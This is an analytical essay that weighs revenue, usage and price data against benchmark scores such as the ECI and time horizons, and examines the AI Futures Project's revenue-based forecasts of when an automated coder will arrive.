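Random assignment is the most reliable of these methods, but only the seller can use it, and running two models takes extra computing power. Users may also guess which model they have and give the weaker one easier work, so the seller should count completed tasks of each length as well as the success rate. Letting people choose the old model would bias the comparison, because those who stay with it are probably those whose work gains least from the new one. No company redesigns a department around a model that only half its staff can use, so even a perfect experiment lasting a few months will miss most of the value of reorganising.

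Outsiders can instead compare fields where adoption is similar but capability has improved by different amounts. Suppose 30 per cent of firms use AI in each of two fields, and benchmark scores rise steeply in one and hardly at all in the other. If tasks per firm triple in the first field and grow 1.8-fold in the second, 1.8-fold is an estimate of the growth that learning and wider use would have produced without better models. The remaining factor of about 1.7 may come from better models. The analyst needs benchmarks with room to improve in both fields, and evidence that use was growing at the same pace in both before the scores diverged.

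The main weakness of this method is that the fields may differ in other ways. Two fields with the same adoption rate can be at different points on their S-curves if one has a lower ceiling. Developers may also have improved models most where demand was already rising. Programming is a particularly bad comparison. Users can test code easily, so use would probably have grown faster there even if capability had improved equally everywhere. A closer match would be translation into two languages, one in which models have improved a lot and one in which they have improved very little, because translators do much the same work with similar tools in both.

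## Setting the economic series beside the benchmark trend

Comparing matched fields requires detailed usage data, which outsiders rarely have, but they do have revenue estimates and benchmark scores. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the relation between the two to predict when AI will be able to take over programming.

### From revenue to a date

The group fitted the leading AI developer's run rate as an exponential function of the ECI:

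$$R = R_0 \cdot 10^{(E - E_0)/k}$$

Here $R$ is the run rate when the index stands at $E$, $R_0$ and $E_0$ are today's values, and $k$ is the number of index points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue. The group found that $k$ had been about 15 so far. It then guessed $R^*$, the leader's run rate when it first has an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the index rises by $g$ points a year, the wait in years is

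$$T = \frac{k}{g}\,\log_{10}\frac{R^*}{R_0}$$

Suppose $R^*$ is 1 trillion dollars, a figure invented for this example. Anthropic's run rate was 65 billion dollars at the end of July 2026, so it would have to grow 15.4-fold, which requires a gain of 17.8 index points if $k$ is 15. At 14 points a year that would take about 15 months, so the automated coder would arrive in November 2027. The group's full model lets $g$ vary, so slower data centre construction would delay the date and AI that speeds up AI research would bring it forward.

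The group also estimates the same date using two older or more direct methods. One extrapolates METR's time horizons to a length that would correspond to an automated coder. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simple version, the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put today's speedup at 2 times, the doubling time at 5 months and the speedup of an automated coder at 20 times. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

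All three methods gave similar dates. The group called this surprising and "somewhat encouraging", and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in the forecast as a result.

### How independent the three methods are

The same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. One of them had seen the output of the simple speedup model before setting the parameters for the full model.

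Such a bias could easily produce agreement because the methods are so flexible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one parameter in an earlier version of the group's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The speedup method is less sensitive, but its date still shifts substantially. Kokotajlo treats a present speedup of 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound. Using that value and leaving the other two numbers unchanged moves the date from May 2028 to spring 2030.

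The three methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is closer to one and a half independent results than to three. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, the speedup is for programmers, and coding agents produced much of the recent revenue growth. All three methods also use the same forecast of how fast computing power and algorithms will improve, so an error in that forecast would shift all three dates together.

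Some of the shared evidence is thin. The estimate of how fast the speedup is growing relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level, as the group points out, but an exaggeration that grew with the excitement about coding agents would distort the growth rate a great deal.

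The AI Futures Project says that its revenue fit ignores how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers and how much profit it makes on that service. This is a weakness because the profit margin has changed a great deal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about six times as much revenue per dollar of serving cost as a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about two-thirds of its revenue growth over that year. Better models probably account for part of that. But a company cannot keep improving its margin at this rate, because the cost of serving can't fall below zero per cent of revenue.

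The forecasters try to allow for this by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but they assume a current rate of five- to sevenfold because they expect a slowdown. In their model the index rises by 15 points a year, so these rates imply a $k$ of 18 to 21, rather than the 15 they found in the data. The correction is sensible, but it makes the revenue method's date depend on the forecasters' expectations as well as on the fit.

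The group had more doubts about revenue eight months earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that revenue trends change "all the time" and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI. The new method deals with the first problem by tying revenue to capability, but the second remains because someone still has to guess $R^*$.

### The same conversion with other choices

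To check $k$, an analyst first needs the growth rate of the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores up to December 2025. Before April 2024 the slope was 8.3 points per year (90 per cent interval 6 to 11), and afterwards it was 15.5 (13 to 18). The intervals do not overlap, so the acceleration is fairly secure, but the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

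Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with data from September 2026, separating reasoning models from the rest. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. The two analyses divide the models differently, so the difference between 15.5 and 14 doesn't mean progress slowed. In both, the index has recently grown about twice as fast as before.

The conversion involves more choices on the revenue side. The highest model score rose 19.8 points, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 at the start of 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by August 2026. The table compares this gain with four revenue series, using run rates from You and Bye, then applies each $k$ to the example with the invented threshold of 1 trillion dollars.

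| Whose revenue | Start of 2025 to summer 2026 (billion dollars) | Growth | Index points per tenfold | Automated coder in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 to 65 | 65-fold | 10.9 | July 2027 |
| Both companies | 6.5 to 105 | 16-fold | 16.4 | December 2027 |
| Whichever company led | 5.5 to 65 | 12-fold | 18.5 | February 2028 |
| OpenAI | 5.5 to 40 | 7-fold | 23.0 | July 2028 |

The answer more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row. The leader's figure also mixes accounting methods, because OpenAI led at the start and Anthropic at the end. If OpenAI's gross revenue was already 1.4 times its net revenue in early 2025, the leader's $k$ rises to about 21.

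The combined figure also depends on the starting date. It is 21.4 points instead of 16.4 when measured from the start of 2024, when GPT-4 had the best score. Using each company's own best model instead of the industry's best gives 15.5 for Anthropic and 22.1 for OpenAI. The Anthropic result is close to the group's 15, but there was no strong reason to choose Anthropic's figure in advance.

In the example, these choices move the date by only about a year, because revenue grew fast on any of them. The guess about $R^*$ matters more. With the leader's $k$, a threshold of 300 billion dollars gives June 2027 and one of 3 trillion gives October 2028. If the index slowed to 6 points a year, the original threshold would not be reached until spring 2030. Most of the uncertainty in the revenue method therefore comes from the threshold and the future pace of the index, neither of which can be determined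 from past revenue.

### Why a close fit proves little

Across four points (the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and August 2026), the logarithm of the two companies' combined revenue run rate has a correlation of 0.98 with the best ECI score and 0.99 with the calendar date. Any quantity that rises at a constant rate over time would therefore predict their revenue slightly better than the capability index does.

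Any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly, even if nothing connects them. Each new point is higher than the last in both series, so it adds to the correlation without testing whether one series responds to the other. With only four points the exact values mean little, but monthly figures would not fix the problem, because they would only add points along the same two rising lines.

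A better test asks whether revenue speeds up when capability does. If $k$ were a stable feature of the AI market, it should be about the same in every period:

| Period | Rise in the best ECI score, points a year | Growth in combined revenue, per year | Index points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 3.1-fold | 34 |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 4.7-fold | 19 |
| January to August 2026 | about 12 | 7.5-fold | 14 |

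The value of $k$ fell by more than half. Revenue growth rose in every period, while the index rose at the same pace or perhaps a little more slowly. The scores have errors of several points, especially at the start of 2024, and o1 came out two weeks before the end of that year. But replacing the scores with a smooth trend of 14 points a year gives the same result, because steady growth in the index cannot explain accelerating growth in revenue.

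Assuming that revenue lags the index by one year does not fix the poor fit between them. Comparing each year's index gain with the next year's revenue growth gives about 25 index points per tenfold increase in revenue for the 2024 gain and 14 for the 2025 gain.

A lag of a year or two between the index and revenue fits the data better, but it could explain only one of three episodes. The index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, and by 2026 revenue growth, in logarithms, was about 80 per cent faster than it had been in 2024, which is consistent with such a lag. However, OpenAI's revenue grew fastest before the index sped up, from only 28 million dollars in 2022 to a run rate of 1 billion in 2023. Then, in autumn 2026, growth in the two companies' revenue fell back to roughly threefold a year, although the best score on the index had risen from 162 to 166.

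Capability may still affect revenue. The index may measure the wrong mix of skills, or customers may respond to a model passing a threshold rather than to each extra point. Both explanations are possible in the best-known case.

### Did Opus 4.5 start the boom?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around then, and the company's revenue growth did accelerate soon afterwards. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, give figures for the first half of 2025, which make a before-and-after comparison possible:

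| Period | Anthropic's run rate (billion dollars) | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 1 to 4 | 26% |
| Second half of 2025 | 4 to 9 | 14% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 9 to more than 27 | at least 44% |
| April to July 2026 | more than 27 to 65 | at most 25% |

Growth roughly tripled in the quarter after the release and then slowed, as one would expect if many customers had discovered at about the same time that agents could do useful work.

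Opus 4.5 did not stand out on the ECI, though. It scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 had in August and three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. An analyst who watched only the index would have expected the boom to happen at Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155 in December, yet OpenAI's growth slowed early in the new year.

Opus 4.5 stood out much more on time horizons. Its horizon was about 289 minutes, compared with 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released by OpenAI five days earlier. The intervals are very wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes for Opus and from 75 to 348 for the OpenAI model, so the gap could be much smaller, though its direction fits the economic data. Ho and colleagues had noticed that Claude models did better on a leading coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of images and geography. If customers were mainly buying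 coding, an index that averages over many skills would not show why they chose Claude.

This is a reasonable explanation, but analysts found it after seeing the revenue. Someone who can choose between the ECI, time horizons and a coding benchmark will usually find one on which the successful model did well.

There are several other explanations for the boom, and they don't exclude one another:

- **The product.** O'Laughlin and colleagues call Opus 4.5 the engine of the change, but they attribute much of it to how Claude Code reads files, plans, uses tools and checks its results. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, which offers a similar agent to people who don't program.
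- **Wider adoption.** Only 31 per cent of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used coding agents, although 84 per cent used AI. Agents could therefore spread quickly among people who were already paying for AI.
- **Other models.** GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 all came out within eleven weeks of Opus 4.5, so revenue for the first quarter reflects all of them.

Customers switching from OpenAI to Anthropic cannot explain all the growth, because the two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the same quarter. The boom also followed earlier growth. Claude Code already had a run rate above 500 million dollars in September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to a statement quoted in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own earlier forecasts.

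Coincidence is also a serious problem because developers release new models so often. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the top score on the ECI every 53 days on average. A date picked at random from that period had an 87 per cent chance of falling within two months after one of these releases. If revenue had accelerated for an unrelated reason, an analyst would very likely still have found a new model to credit, so timing alone is very weak evidence that the model caused the growth.

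This case is more valuable because some people made predictions before the revenue arrived. On 5 February, O'Laughlin and colleagues predicted that Claude Code would let Anthropic far outgrow OpenAI in 2026, and over the next six months Anthropic did. They also reported that Claude Code was writing 4 per cent of public code changes on GitHub, and expected the figure to pass 20 per cent by the end of the year. Their correct forecast of Anthropic's growth is decent evidence that agents had become much more useful. It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.5 in particular, because the forecast also relied on the product's design and Anthropic's growing supply of chips.

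### Do higher-scoring models win customers or higher prices?

Comparing models on sale at the same time avoids the problem that two rising series correlate even when they are unrelated. If benchmark scores measure something customers value, a higher-scoring model should sell more at the same price, or sell as much at a higher price.

The company with the highest-scoring model did not have the fastest revenue growth in 2025. Anthropic's best model was 8 points behind OpenAI's on the ECI at the start of the year and 5 points behind at the end, but Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold while OpenAI's grew less than fourfold.

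Changes in the benchmark gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fit the revenue data better than the size of the gap does. Between early 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 28 points and OpenAI's by 19, and Anthropic's revenue grew nine times as much as OpenAI's. One would expect this if capability attracts customers. But this compares only two companies, and Anthropic was so much smaller at the start that its revenue could have grown faster even if it had not caught up on benchmarks.

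A proper test would need more sellers and would have to account for how briefly any company holds the top score. The lead passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times from early 2025 to June 2026, and Google's two periods in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days. Few businesses could have tested a new supplier and signed a contract in that time.

Du finds that the market became much less concentrated over three years. The sum of the squared market shares, the usual measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is like going from about two equal sellers to about five. Buyers apparently find several models good enough, or prefer different ones for different work, because one company at a time would dominate if customers always bought the highest-scoring model.

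Prices give more support to the idea that people pay for quality. Reasoning models, which score higher, cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models in Du's data. But much of this premium seems to have little to do with scores. DeepSeek's R1 was only three points behind OpenAI's o1 on the ECI but sold for a small fraction of the price. The average may depend heavily on a few very expensive models, and a high list price doesn't show that many customers paid it.

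Usage volumes help with that last objection. Aubakirova and colleagues point to heavy use of costly models such as Claude Sonnet on OpenRouter, where users could easily switch to cheaper ones. They conclude that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or that they trust more. Only the first of these reasons concerns capability. The cleanest evidence still comes from customers who switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor, because the two models had the same brand and almost the same price.

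### Revenue also raises scores

Revenue also affects capability, although the comparison so far has treated capability as the cause and revenue as the effect. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces better AI.

This makes the match between revenue and benchmark scores less informative. Suppose a developer's models stopped becoming more useful, but marketing still tripled its revenue. It could spend the money on training, including training aimed at popular benchmarks, and its scores would rise the next year. Revenue and scores would then rise together even though the gains were hollow. Because the loop makes a match more probable under hollow gains, the likelihood ratio gives less support to real gains.

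Investors can start the same process before any customer pays. If they expect high revenue in 2028, they will fund a data centre in 2026, and that expectation will lead to both the benchmark scores and the later revenue.

Du finds that a model that cost 1 per cent more to train had a price about 0.43 per cent higher, so doubling the training cost goes with a price about 35 per cent higher. This link could also run in either direction. Expensive training may produce models that customers value more, larger models may cost more to run, or developers may set higher prices to recover what they spent.

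Timing helps separate the two directions of causation. Revenue earned after a release cannot have improved a model that had already finished training. If existing customers spend more in the weeks after the release, the cause must be the model or something else that happened at the same time. Revenue takes longer to improve models through computing power, because a company has to obtain chips, run experiments and train the next model. Comparisons over weeks are therefore much less exposed to reverse causation than comparisons over years, such as the AI Futures Project's fit.

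The loop may also have been weaker in 2025 than its description suggests. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that nobody had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. During that year, the best ECI score rose by more than 12 points. If the guess is right, much larger training runs did not cause the rise, though revenue could still have contributed by paying for research and experiments. The group stresses that it is very unsure about the size of training runs.

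### A scenario with numbers written down in advance

The strongest comparisons come from people who predicted both capability and revenue before seeing either. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research by the end of 2027. The scenario included enough figures for the group to grade it later by calculating a pace for each prediction. A pace of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

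The first grading, in February 2026, put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was one of the few measures ahead of schedule, with OpenAI's annual run rate at about 20 billion dollars, compared with 18 billion in the scenario. Capability was mostly behind. The scenario had expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. The speedup of AI research was also well behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup.

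A separate forecasting survey for 2025 went wrong in the same way. Its respondents predicted a score of 88 per cent on the same benchmark by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. In both cases, AI companies earned more than forecasters expected from models that were less capable than expected, at least at coding. The forecasters had misjudged how much revenue a given level of capability would bring in, and this makes it difficult to infer capability from revenue.

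How progress compares with a forecast can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used. The time horizon at 80 per cent success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the scenario's forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of what the scenario predicted. The scenario had the leading company reaching a revenue run rate of 55 billion dollars in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by the end of July. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. Kokotajlo counts this pace-based forecast as a fourth method that agrees with the other three.

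The score rose from 65 per cent partly because the group dropped some old predictions from the second grading, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where results had fallen short of the forecast. The score also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 to 84. The group reasonably preferred categories because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, but the gap between the two methods is about as large as the apparent improvement between February and August.

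This overall pace combines revenue with measures as different as company valuations and how many people name technology as the country's most important problem. The scenario's least accurate prediction was about public concern, which provides little evidence about what the models can do. For checking capability, the separate grades are more useful than the average because they show that revenue and the measures of coding ability are moving at different speeds.

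### The series side by side

The growth rates below cover different periods, and several rows measure different kinds of quantity, so a larger number does not mean a better match.

| Series | Growth | Main distortion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | About 14 points a year | Weight on coding and mathematics; leaked questions | A trend to be tested |
| METR's time horizons | About tenfold a year | Tasks cleaner than paid work | A trend to be tested |
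| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About 4.5-fold a year to August 2026, then slower | Wider adoption, prices and margins | Good evidence that the models are useful; poor gauge of how fast they improve |
| Tokens through Google's model interfaces | About 4.5-fold in the year to October 2026 | Agents that reread text; longer prompts | Weak support |
| Coding and mathematics in Claude's usage records | Down from 40% to 34% on Claude.ai; up from 44% to about 50% in the API | New users; work moving between products | Inconclusive |
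| Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | From 23% to 46% in seven months | Changing mix of tasks; unusual users | Closest match to the growth of time horizons, at a much lower level |
| Coding speedup reported by Anthropic's staff | From 1.25 to 4 times in seven months | Self-assessment; two different averages | Right direction, doubtful size |
| American businesses using AI (Census) | From 17.3% to 22% in about nine months | A ceiling of 100%; question wording | No test of the pace of progress |
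| Quality-adjusted price | Down 29% to 59% a year | Benchmark scores enter the calculation | Not independent evidence |
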